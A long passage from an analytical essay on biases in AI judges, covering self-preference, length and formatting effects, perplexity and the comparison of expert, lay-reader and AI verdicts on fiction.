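Scores showed a less consistent pattern than ranks. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than other judges did on a scale from 0 to 5, yet ranked them above 93.7% of the competition. Ansari and colleagues rely mainly on ranks because a strict judge can give its own work low scores and still favour it by scoring other work even lower.

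Answer Rank Bias compares an AI judge's rankings with those of other AI judges, because physicians have not finished reviewing the answers. It therefore cannot detect a preference that all the judges share. If every judge overrates a certain kind of answer, those answers rise in all of their rankings, and the comparison does not reveal the error.

### How both results can hold

The two studies' results differ even when expressed in the same units. Moving up one place in a list of eight means winning one more of seven comparisons, so 1.22 places corresponds to about 17 percentage points, while Żatuchin's upper bound for the own-model premium was about four.

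Part of the explanation may be that the judges' own text was always compared with human text in the study of products, papers and films, but with seven other machine answers in the medical study. A judge might score a human text at 5, other models' texts between 8.0 and 8.2, and its own at 8.3. It would then choose every machine text over the human one, showing no extra preference for its own, but would always put its own first in a ranking of machine texts alone. This can't be the full explanation, because the older judges chose machine-written abstracts only about 61% of the time, which left plenty of room for an extra preference for their own text to show.

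The content of the texts probably matters more. Two descriptions of a kettle written from the same list of features differ mainly in wording. A medical answer also involves choices, such as which drug to try first or which risk to mention, and a model will probably favour the same choices when it judges as when it writes. GPT-5.6 Sol may have ranked its own answers highly because it agreed with them. Żatuchin makes this point about an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2024), where models chose between retrieved passages and passages that models had written to answer a question. His method gives an own-model premium of 14.8 points on that experiment's results, but a model's own text there was also the text that agreed with it.

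The medical study also used models about two years newer, and neither study tested the other's models, so a real change over time is possible. Results also vary a good deal between judges. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), which Żatuchin cites, tested 20 judges on pairs of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own output and nine favoured the other output.

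Even if the judge had no preference for machine prose, a tendency to agree with the AI writer's opinions would be a problem for the hundred essays. If the judge and the writer are the same model, they will probably rate the same objections as serious and the same thesis as plausible, which puts an expert who disagrees at a disadvantage. Using another company's model as the judge should help, but only to the extent that the two models' opinions differ.

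### Résumés

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether language models favour their own writing when they screen job applicants. They took 2,245 real résumés that people wrote before language models were widely used. Nine models each read a résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new summary within a set range of lengths. Each model then acted as a recruiter and chose between its own summary and the applicant's.

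Eight of the nine models favoured their own summaries over human ones. The gap between the two selection rates ranged from 26 to 98 percentage points, where 98 means choosing the machine summary 99 times in 100. After the researchers controlled for length, vocabulary, tone and similar features, the larger models still showed gaps of 67 to 82 points. GPT-4o had the largest, 82 points, which is equivalent to choosing its own summary about 91% of the time over a human one with the same measured features.

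Those controls do not cover everything that makes a summary good. In one published example, the applicant's summary begins "Obtain a position working in customer service" and mentions almost no concrete experience. GPT-4o's version lists the applicant's languages, degree and earlier jobs, taken from the rest of the résumé, so a human recruiter might well prefer it. To address this, Xu and colleagues recruited 18 people to compare summaries. They report that the three models tested this way consistently chose their own text even where the people preferred the applicant's. They also had the models polish the existing summaries without adding or removing information. The preference weakened, but still exceeded 90 points for some models.

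The paper calls all of this self-preference, but comparing a model's own text with a human's cannot separate self-preference from a preference for machine text in general. The comparisons between models suggest the general preference accounts for more of the effect. After the statistical controls, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over two rivals' by 12 and 15.5 points, while GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's to its own and Llama 3.3 70B showed no clear preference. Measured against the human verdicts, none of the three had a significant bias toward itself. The results fit Żatuchin's finding fairly well.

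In a simulated hiring round, a model shortlisted four of ten résumés. Five had summaries written by humans, and five had the model's own versions of those summaries. Averaged over three models, the résumés with model-written summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation.

Xu and colleagues also tried two remedies. Instructing the judge to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text reduced GPT-4o's gap from 82 points to 61, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 79 to 30. Adding two much smaller models to GPT-4o's panel and taking the majority vote reduced its gap to 30. Replacing those two models with coin tosses would still reduce the gap to about 41 points, with the majority choosing the machine summary about 70% of the time. Random votes weaken any preference, including a correct one, so a smaller gap does not by itself show that a panel judges better.

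### When a preference is deserved

Sceptics of self-preference research point out that a good writer who is also a good judge should often prefer their own work. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this on mathematics problems, factual questions and programming tasks with checkable answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others, and the researchers looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

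Models that solved more problems were also better judges, and most of their self-preference was legitimate. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, it was right nearly 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because its own answer was seldom the wrong one. The second figure matters more for a claim that AI surpasses experts, because the claim is false if the expert's work is often better, and this judge usually chose wrongly in those cases.

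Even the 86% may mislead, according to Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. A model that fails a problem is usually also bad at judging answers to it. It may choose its own wrong answer because it cannot tell which answer is right, not because the answer is its own. Their remedy is a control. For each problem that the judge got wrong, they find another model that also got it wrong, and ask the judge to compare this other wrong answer with the same correct one. The bias is then

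Δ = *s*(own wrong answer) − *s*(other model's wrong answer)

where *s* is the probability that the judge votes for the wrong answer.

On one set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 54.1% chance of winning and other models' wrong answers 34.1%. Only the 20-point difference counts as self-preference. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers 32.9% and the others' 37.6%, so it showed no bias toward itself. When this control for wrong answers was applied to four earlier studies, covering 37,448 comparisons, only 51% of the examples remained statistically significant and about 90% of the apparent self-preference disappeared. The rest was concentrated in certain models and tasks. For example, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers to factual questions by 23 points.

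Confusion could also explain some of the medical results, though not the largest. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average. The other judges put the two Qwen models' answers near the bottom, so random ranking by the Qwen models would look like self-preference. The outside judges placed GPT-5.6 Terra's answers at about 3.7, so random ranking by Terra would have moved them down, but Terra placed them at about 1.4.

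Most domains where quality is a matter of taste have no answer key on which to build such a control. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead use the majority verdict of three other AI models, which they call the gold judgment. A judge's bias is the win rate it gives its own answers minus the win rate the gold judgment gives them. This correction can reverse a conclusion. The gold judgment gave Qwen2.5-72B's answers a win rate of 54.5% against those of Llama 3.1 70B, while Qwen gave them 52.3%, so Qwen slightly underrated its own work. Comparing Qwen's figure only with the 50.0% that Llama gave would have suggested mild self-preference by Qwen.

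Small models did much worse. Qwen2.5-0.5B overstated its win rate by 41.7 points, and the 14-billion-parameter version by 2.1. Wording accounted for part of the bias. When another model rewrote both sides' answers in the same lively style, the bias of the untuned Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

To check the gold judgment, the researchers had people compare 100 pairs of answers. The people gave one model a win rate of 63% and the gold judgment gave it 66%, and the two agreed on 74 of the pairs. That is decent support for using the gold judgment to compare machine answers with each other, but not with human work. Suppose that a judge's rating of a machine essay is the sum of three parts: the essay's quality, a bonus that all AI judges give machine text, and a bonus for the judge's own model. The gold judgment contains the first two parts, so subtracting it leaves only the third.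 The measurement therefore misses the shared bonus, which still affects every verdict. To measure that bonus, a study has to include people who judge the same texts, as the studies of products and résumés did.

### What the judge is told about the author

Authorship labels tend to push AI judges toward text labelled as human. In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial incident in 99 styles. People and AI models compared Queneau's passages with GPT-4's versions, either without labels, with correct labels or with the labels swapped. The labels shifted preferences toward whichever passage was labelled human, by 13.7 percentage points among 556 people and by 34.3 points among 13 AI models. The models presumably picked up this bias from human writing.

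According to Żatuchin's summary of *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), self-preference disappeared on three of four grading criteria once the researchers controlled for answer quality and for how strict each judge was. However, labelling an answer as the judge's own still changed its score. In the medical study, Ansari and colleagues found that revealing which model had written each answer reduced the average bias only slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15, so recognising a name cannot be the main cause of the bias.

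An AI judge may thus favour machine prose when it doesn't know the author and mark the same prose down when told that a machine wrote it. Blinding is still right, since a label is no evidence of quality. But blinding removes only the bias against the AI system, so its win rate may well be higher in a blind test than in a labelled one.

### What the preference shows about quality

An AI judge's preference for machine text does not show that the text is worse. In the table above, people also usually chose GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, though less often than the AI judges did. If experts would also have preferred the AI's essays, a biased judge would pick the right winner but overstate the margin.

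The size of the exaggeration depends heavily on the material, as a rough illustration from the 2025 figures shows. People chose GPT-4's abstracts 61% of the time and AI judges chose them 78% of the time, so the AI judges' odds of choosing the machine text were about 2.3 times as high. If the essay judge is biased by the same factor, the AI's 90% win rate, or odds of 9 to 1, would fall to about 4 to 1 with human judges, who would choose its essays about 80% of the time. The factor for films (1.7) gives 84%, but the factor for products (14) gives 38%, which would mean that the experts win. None of these is an estimate of the true rate, because nobody knows which factor fits essays by current models, and the people in that study were not expert readers.

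The experimenter could roughly estimate the factor by adapting the résumé study's method. An unrelated model would polish each expert's essay without changing its argument or length, and the AI judge would compare the polished versions with the AI system's essays. If the win rate stayed near 90%, a preference for machine prose would be an unlikely explanation of the original result. A fall to 60% could mean that the judge had been favouring machine prose, or that polishing had improved the essays. Experts could settle which by comparing the polished and original versions blind. If they saw no improvement, the drop would indicate how much of the AI system's lead came from the judge's preference for machine prose.

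## How length and fluency affect AI verdicts

AI judges learn partly from human ratings, and people often rate a longer answer higher because it contains more, so a judge can learn to treat length itself as a sign of quality. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes research from 2023 on reward models, which score answers so that the scores can be used to train other models. The reward models gave longer answers higher scores even when the extra text did not make the answers more helpful. In the essay test, an AI system could win by writing 1,200 words where the experts wrote 800, even if its argument was no better.

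When an AI judge gives longer essays higher scores, the length itself may be raising the scores, or the better essays may happen to be longer. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to change an essay's length without changing its content and see whether the verdict changes.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, ran such a test on five models from 2024 and 2025. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. Llama 3.3 70B chose the padded version 22 more times than the original, Gemini 2.5 Pro 20 more and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12 more. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the original slightly more often, by 2 and 6 pairs. In another 25 pairs, Soumik cut a full answer to about 40% of its length, so the longer version was more complete. Every judge chose the full answer at least 22 times. The Llama and Gemini judges could therefore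 pick out a more complete answer, but they also favoured padding.

Formatting had a larger effect. Soumik compared the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the notation chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold type. On 30 of these pairs, two human annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five AI judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time, close to the human rate.

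### Long answers to the wrong questions

Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026) investigated the effect of length in *The Unreliable Judges*. They had 71 human experts and six language models evaluate human and AI answers to clinical questions. The AI judges strongly favoured the AI answers, but this could be because those answers were better.

Neither the expert evaluators nor the AI judges could reliably tell who had written an answer. The AI judges therefore probably did not reward machine text because they recognised it, though they could still have responded to features that machine text tends to have.

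The AI judges' scores rose with an answer's length and the variety of its vocabulary, while the experts' scores did not. If the longer answers had generally been medically better, the experts' scores should have risen with length too. But this is a correlation, and the longer answers might have had some other property that raised the AI judges' scores but not the experts'.

To test whether verbosity caused the bias, Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues used a technique called steering on an AI judge. A language model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers, called hidden states. Researchers find a pattern in these numbers that distinguishes wordy text from concise text, then strengthen or weaken it while the model judges an answer. The answer itself stays the same, so any change in its score comes from the intervention. The researchers concluded that verbosity was a major cause of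 the bias. However, the pattern may also carry information about detail or thoroughness, in which case steering changes more than how the judge represents length.

In the last test, which does not depend on interpreting hidden states, the researchers shuffled the answers so that each was paired with a question it did not answer. Long answers kept their high scores, but short ones did not. Thoroughness cannot justify the long answers' scores, because they were answers to different questions.

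This is strong evidence that length can outweigh content, but it does not show how much length matters when both texts address the question, as they do in the hundred pairs of essays. A pairwise comparison would also put a relevant answer beside the irrelevant one, which might make the irrelevance easier to notice.

Length bias varies between judges. *Reliability without Validity* measured verbosity bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of general chat questions, and found almost none. The largest value was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini. The paper used a single rubric and one way of measuring the difference in length, and it warns against assuming that the bias has gone away in general. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), five reward models had to pick the correct solution to school mathematics problems. One of them, DeBERTa, picked it 84% of the time when it was verbose and 50% of the time when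 it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise, and one of them fell from 81% to 56% when it was verbose. A report on AI essays therefore can't rely on a general figure for length bias and would need to test its own judge by padding some of the essays.

### Perplexity and the familiarity hypothesis

When an AI judge prefers one of two equally long texts, familiarity may be the reason. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges favour familiar text, meaning text whose wording they can easily predict.

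The usual measure of predictability is perplexity. A language model reads a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives each possible next token a probability. If a text has *N* tokens and the model gave them probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ]

which is the same as 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. Suppose that a model has read "She opened the" and the text continues "door and left". If the model gave these three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. If the text instead continues "door and dissolved", and the model gave "dissolved" a probability of 0.001, the product is 1/8,000 and the perplexity is 20.

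The same text can have a different perplexity for each model. A model's own writing usually has a low perplexity for that model, because it mostly writes words to which it assigns a high probability. If low perplexity leads judges to favour a text, that would explain why some favour their own writing without recognising it. It could also explain why judges share a preference for machine-written text, provided that one model's writing has a low perplexity for other models trained on similar material.

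Wataoka and colleagues tested the idea on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. They sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model, and checked how often the AI judges and the people chose each answer. Four of the six judges favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did, as did the newer Llama models tested later. When answers had similar perplexity, most of the judges chose their own text about as often as other models' text. This suggests that the judges favoured their own text because it was familiar.

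GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference in the study, but the researchers could not obtain its perplexities. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5% when they preferred the other one. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave a list, and people preferred that answer. GPT-4 preferred its own, which began by explaining that it could not see the objects around the user. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that an advanced model may favour answers that follow its own policies, which is a different kind of familiarity from predictable wording.

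### What later work found

Later studies support a link between predictability and verdicts but have not established that one causes the other. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), the study of family preference mentioned earlier, recorded how predictable each answer was to each judge. Text from the judge's own family was more predictable, with an average log-probability per token of −0.69, compared with −1.38 for other text (perplexities of about 2 and 4). Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family preference by 61%, though the rest remained statistically significant.

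Awuni and colleagues do not interpret the 61% as the share that familiarity causes, because some third property, such as clarity, could make a text both easier to predict and better. They propose an experiment that would vary a text's predictability while holding its quality fixed. This is hard because almost any rewording that makes a sentence less predictable also changes how it reads.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge sets of story constraints instead of prose. Models had selected the constraints from a common list, so the sets reflected each model's choices but not its writing style. Self-preference disappeared in this setting, which fits the view that much of the bias comes from wording, although choosing constraints is a much smaller task than writing an essay.

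Perplexity also leaves much of the variation in judges' preferences unexplained. In Zhou, Luo and colleagues' *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), judges compared answers to multiple-choice questions written in different languages. The correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. Even at the same difference in perplexity, the judge studied most closely was more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when it was also in English.

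Text with low perplexity is not necessarily well written. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compared several short machine-written passages and found the lowest perplexities in one made up of repetitions and one with very simple vocabulary. The passage with the highest perplexity was well formed but used the word "carrot" in an unusual context. A judge that rewarded only low perplexity would therefore score repetitive text highly.

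Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, had an AI judge score short stories on 11 criteria. On every criterion, including surprise and originality, its scores fell as perplexity (how hard the text is for a language model to predict) rose. This need not be a mistake, because a story can surprise its readers in ordinary sentences. Human readers also gave slightly lower ratings to less predictable stories, with correlations no stronger than −0.23. Some of the judge's preference for familiar prose may therefore be a preference for readability, which people share. The concern for the hundred essays is that an expert's most original sentence may also be the hardest for the judge to predict.

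### Remedies and their limits

The simplest way to control for length is to compare texts of equal length. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, selected human summaries of 95 to 105 words, asked models for summaries of about 100 words, and showed each pair to nine small judge models in both orders. The judges still rarely chose the human summary, and their preference for the machine version was strongest when the two shared little wording. Length alone cannot explain this result, but no human readers compared the summaries, so the machine versions may have been better.

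Matching lengths can also change the task. If the essay competition required 1,200 words from everyone, an expert who needed only 800 would have to pad. An 800-word limit would keep the AI system from including material that might have improved its essay. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, by Hu, Song and colleagues, presents a test called AdapAlpaca that avoids a fixed limit by matching the reference answer's length to that of the answer being tested. This is practical when a model writes the reference, but experts cannot easily write each essay at several lengths.

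Another remedy is to have a model rewrite both texts in one style. This reduced self-preference in the work by Chen and colleagues described earlier, and researchers have also tried it on peer reviews. But the rewriter may lose a subtle point or repair a weak one, and checking for such changes takes time. Zhou and colleagues, who used GPT-4.1 to restate answers in each judge's style before measuring perplexity, acknowledge that there were too many to check by hand. Rewriting may be reasonable for a medical answer, but style is part of an essay's quality, so judges would not be comparing quite what the experts and the AI system wrote. Removing headings and bullet points, as Soumik recommends, does less damage.

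Statistical adjustment leaves the texts alone and estimates what the verdict would have been at equal length. A simple version is

ln[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = α + β*d*

where *P* is the probability that the AI system's essay wins and *d* is its extra length in hundreds of words. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. Suppose that the AI system's win rate is 90% when its essay is 400 words longer, so that the log-odds are about 2.2, and that each extra hundred words adds 0.3. At equal length, the log-odds would be 2.2 − 4 × 0.3 = 1.0, for a win rate of about 73%.

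That estimate is reliable only if some pairs are close in length. If every AI essay is at least 200 words longer than its rival, the 73% is an extrapolation to pairs unlike any the judge evaluated. The adjustment also accounts only for features the researcher measured. When Awuni and colleagues added controls for length and general similarity of style, the family preference did not shrink.

Researchers can also change the judge. When Soumik made judges reason step by step before giving a verdict, Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias toward markdown fell from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.68 to 0.49, on a scale where 1 means always choosing markdown. No method he tried reduced the preference for length in every judge. *One Bias After Another* corrected for length inside its reward models. The model that had found only 56% of the verbose correct solutions then found 76%, with no loss on the concise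 ones. But outside researchers can't apply such a correction to a commercial judge whose internals are private.

### When length is a merit

One objection to all of these controls is that a longer answer may be better because it contains more. Completeness was one of the five criteria on which Ansari and colleagues had models score medical answers, and a complete answer to a complicated question can't always be short. If the AI system's essays are longer because they deal with objections that the experts ignored, adjusting for length removes part of what made them better.

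Hu and colleagues make this objection more precise. They attribute wins to two factors. One is desirability, which includes correctness and consistency and does not depend on length. The other is "information mass", the amount of information in the answer, which does depend on length. They argue that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. Containing more information is a better reason to win than padding, but the information can be irrelevant. The shuffled clinical answers presumably contained as much information as before, but none of it helped with the new question.

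The essay experimenter could separate length from content by having an editor make two new versions of each AI essay. One would keep every argument but be cut to the length of the expert's essay. The other would keep the original length but replace the additional arguments with restatements of the remaining ones. If the judge preferred only the short version to the expert's essay, the additional arguments had caused its original preference. If it preferred only the padded version, that would suggest length was the cause.

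Experts would still have to decide whether the additional arguments improved the essay, since an AI judge might reward a fourth objection that a philosopher would find tedious. They could compare the original with a version that left those arguments out, without knowing which was which. Being brief can also make an essay better, particularly for a busy reader, and the medical benchmark HealthBench Professional penalizes length. If the experts still preferred the longer essay after accounting for the extra reading time, its length would be no reason to discount the AI judge's verdict.

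## Fiction and literary prose: experts, ordinary readers and AI judges

Fiction is a hard test of premise 4 because experts care about qualities an AI judge may miss, such as a narrator's voice. In the most careful experiment so far, trained writers and AI models imitated the same well-known authors, and trained writers judged the imitations without knowing who wrote each one.

Two papers report the results. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) treats them as evidence for copyright disputes, while *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) also includes interviews conducted with the writers afterwards. The experts' verdicts in the two papers almost certainly come from one experiment, so they should count once. Both papers have 28 writers, 50 authors and the same numbers of pairs,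 and their figures for agreement among the experts match to two decimal places. The copyright paper had 516 ordinary readers, however, and the other had 131.

### Imitating fifty authors

All but one of the 28 writers had finished or were taking a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual graduate degree for creative writers in the United States. For each task, a writer received 20 excerpts from an author, a description of the author's style, and a summary of a real passage by that author. The writer then wrote a version of the passage in 200 to 450 words. Writers chose whom to imitate, had no deadline and earned $75 for each excerpt they wrote. Three writers imitated each author, which produced 150 human excerpts. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and wrote 50 excerpts each.

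For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further on new examples. They bought each author's books, cut them into short passages and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one. They then trained a separate copy of the model for each author to turn those descriptions back into the author's prose. They excluded the passage that the human writers had imitated from this training. Each copy wrote one excerpt, and the researchers compared it with all three human versions, which made 90 pairs in total.

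Three experts judged each pair, and the majority decided. No expert judged a pair that included their own work. When judging style, the experts also saw the author's original passage. The figures below come from the paper that included 131 ordinary readers as judges, with five judging each pair.

| AI excerpts | Question | Experts choosing the AI | Ordinary readers choosing the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
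| Prompted only | Better written | 17.3% | 56.0% |
| Prompted only | Closer to the author's style | 28.0% | 47.3% |
| Fine-tuned | Better written | 62.2% | 68.9% |
| Fine-tuned | Closer to the author's style | 81.1% | 80.0% |

Majority voting makes the experts look more united than they were. The copyright paper reports individual choices instead, as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. It divides the odds that a reader picks an AI excerpt by the odds that a reader picks a human one. Since every pair has exactly one winner, the second odds are the first turned upside down, and the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds:

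OR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)]²

where *p* is the share of choices that went to the AI. For writing quality, the experts' odds ratio was 0.13 with prompting, which gives *p* = 0.27, and 1.87 after fine-tuning, which gives 0.58. An individual expert therefore chose the human text about 73% of the time at first and the AI's text 58% of the time later. The 95% interval for the 58% runs from roughly 52% to 63%, so the experts' preference did reverse, but the AI's lead on quality was modest. It also rests on only 30 AI excerpts, each used three times.

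The human baseline was strong in some ways, as several of the writers have since won major fellowships or signed contracts with large publishers. But they were imitating someone else, and Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues (2026) note in *Fabula*, a paper about a Google DeepMind app for fiction writers, that writers find this task contrived because they mainly want to develop their own voice. The fine-tuned models had also been trained on everything the imitated author had published, on average 583 times as much text as the prompt contained, while the writers had 20 excerpts and whatever else they had read. The comparison is reasonable for a publisher wondering what it could get for $81, the median cost of fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words, but it is a poor way to decide who writes better. The study also didn't test whether the AI wrote as well as the imitated authors, because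 the researchers left the original passages out of the quality contest in case judges recognised them or found them online.

The three models date from 2024, so the prompted results are weak evidence of how experts would rate current models. The fine-tuned results remain more useful as evidence of what is possible, since a newer model trained the same way would presumably do at least as well.

### Were the experts prejudiced?

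When experts disagree with an AI judge, people who trust the judge can argue that the experts recognise machine prose and mark it down out of loyalty to their trade. Hiding the author's name does not rule this out if the style reveals that an AI wrote the text.

The same experts chose the AI's version in most pairs once the models had been fine-tuned, so they were not rejecting machine writing regardless of its quality. They may still have been penalising whatever looked machine-made. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. Experts with that bias would have stopped penalising the AI's writing when they could no longer spot it, and their verdicts would have moved toward the AI in the same way.

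Prejudice against AI does not by itself explain why individual experts chose the fine-tuned text 58% of the time for quality and 74% for style. If they had disliked only the machine origin of the early excerpts, and the writing had been equally good, they should have chosen the AI text about 50% of the time once its origin was hidden. Prejudice could explain the whole of the earlier result only if the prompted excerpts were already better than the human ones and the experts' reasons for rejecting them were excuses.

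The experts' reasons were fairly specific. They quoted particular lines and described how the narrator's point of view shaped the meaning, or where an image was effective. In a pair of excerpts imitating Annie Ernaux, two experts independently faulted the same one for explaining too much. Their agreement makes it less likely that they invented the reason after the fact.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also tried to measure what the experts had disliked. With prompted models, the more confident the detector was that a machine had written an excerpt, the less often experts chose it. The density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of that link, and three measured features of style together accounted for 25.4%. After fine-tuning, clichés explained almost nothing, which fits the view that fine-tuning removed real faults. But the three features leave about three quarters of the original link unexplained.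 The rest could be due to faults that nobody measured or to experts recognising machine writing. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026) gives some reason to suspect recognition. Its 19 annotators identified machine text with 87.6% accuracy across nine languages, and people did not always prefer the human text, particularly when they could not clearly tell its source.

So prejudice alone does not explain the experts' verdicts, although it may have contributed to their preference for the human writers in 83% of prompted pairs. Asking the experts to guess the author after each verdict would help to show how much it contributed. If they also disliked the prompted excerpts that they thought were human work, recognizing those excerpts as AI writing could not have been the reason.

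Some of the 21 writers interviewed had been confident that they could spot AI. One said she was "pretty horrified" to learn what she had chosen. Another reread their own reasons and thought they had looked mainly for readability, and might have picked the easier text over the more unusual one. Unlike prejudice against AI, this weakness in judging works in the AI's favour.

### What ordinary readers prefer

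The ordinary readers, all college-educated and recruited online, tended to prefer the AI's writing on quality even before the models were fine-tuned. In the larger sample, individual readers chose the prompted AI text about 57% of the time and the fine-tuned text 70% of the time. On style, they split evenly until the models were fine-tuned.

They hardly agreed with one another. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance, was between 0.07 and 0.22 in the smaller sample, compared with 0.41 to 0.67 for the experts. Their overall preference for prompted AI text was therefore slight, and it was statistically clear because they made thousands of choices.

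Their written reasons suggest why they had this preference. They praised text that flowed or was easy to follow, and several complained about text that took effort to read. One reader asked why the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were so "unbearably long". Wallace is famous for very long sentences, so this reader was objecting to a quality the writer had been asked to reproduce.

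This difference between readers may explain much of why studies of AI fiction contradict each other. General readers shown short, clear pieces will tend to prefer the AI's work, while trained writers shown prompted text will tend to prefer the human's. Both results can be accurate for the readers surveyed.

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University had 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three written by people and three by AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. Readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026).

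With 1,682 readers, the ratings of those six stories are precise, but a claim about AI and human fiction in general rests on only three stories of each kind. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six stories are labeled AI, so even if all three AI stories had beaten all three human ones, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 20.

Smaller or less formal tests have the same weakness. The novelist Mark Lawrence posted eight fantasy stories of about 350 words on his blog, and readers preferred the AI's, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories over one by my favorite author in a blind test*. *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026) used a more distinguished baseline, a story by Alberto Moravia, and found that readers slightly preferred two stories made with ChatGPT-4o, but it had only 20 readers and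 one human story. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages and 54% preferred the AI's. That sample is large, but 54% is close to an even split.

The researchers told each Villanova reader, truthfully or falsely, whether a person or an AI had written the story, which let them separate the effect of the text from that of the label. Readers rated AI stories about 3% higher when they believed a person had written them. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that AI stories labelled as human received the highest ratings. In a further experiment with about 900 people, readers identified the author correctly 39% of the time in one test and 52% in another, so without a label they could hardly have marked AI stories down for being written by AI.

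Other evidence on labels is mixed. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes experiments in which people enjoyed identical text less when they believed AI was involved, as Haverals and Martin found for Queneau's passages. But in *Know Your Author* (2026), labels made no reliable difference to ratings of short fiction, and stories with no label had the lowest average rating. Removing labels may therefore raise an AI's ratings among ordinary readers a little, but probably not enough to explain their preference for its writing.

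How well an AI judge agrees with people depends heavily on which people it is checked against. Majorities of ordinary readers chose the AI's text in 84 of the 150 prompted pairs, while majorities of experts did so in only 26, so the two groups disagreed on at least 58 pairs. Researchers could truthfully describe a judge that matched ordinary readers perfectly as "validated against human preferences", even though it would contradict the experts on more than a third of the pairs.

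### An AI judge that gives full marks

Tutone and colleagues, whose AI judge marked stories down for being unpredictable, also compared its scores with human ratings. They used 100 human stories from WritingPrompts, a collection drawn from a Reddit forum, and 100 stories by five language models. People and the AI judge rated the stories out of 5 on 11 dimensions, without being told who had written them. The table shows five of the dimensions.

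| Dimension | People: human stories | People: AI stories | AI judge: human stories | AI judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

People's ratings differed by a statistically significant amount on only two of the 11 dimensions, authenticity and elaboration, and both favoured the AI stories. The AI judge rated the AI stories significantly higher on all 11. The paper calls this self-preference, but the stories came from five models, so it is better described as a shared preference among AI models for AI writing.

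People's average ratings still leaned toward the AI stories on ten of the 11 dimensions, all except surprise, and a study of this size could have missed small differences. The AI judge may have been right that the AI stories were slightly better overall, but by these readers' standard it overstated how clear the difference was. The comparison stories were forum fiction, so even a correct verdict would not apply to expert writers.

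On six of the 11 dimensions, including originality and creativity, the judge gave every AI story a perfect 5. This is a ceiling effect, in which works of different quality all get the highest score on the scale. Because these scores do not vary, researchers cannot use them to identify the best AI story or calculate their correlation with human ratings.

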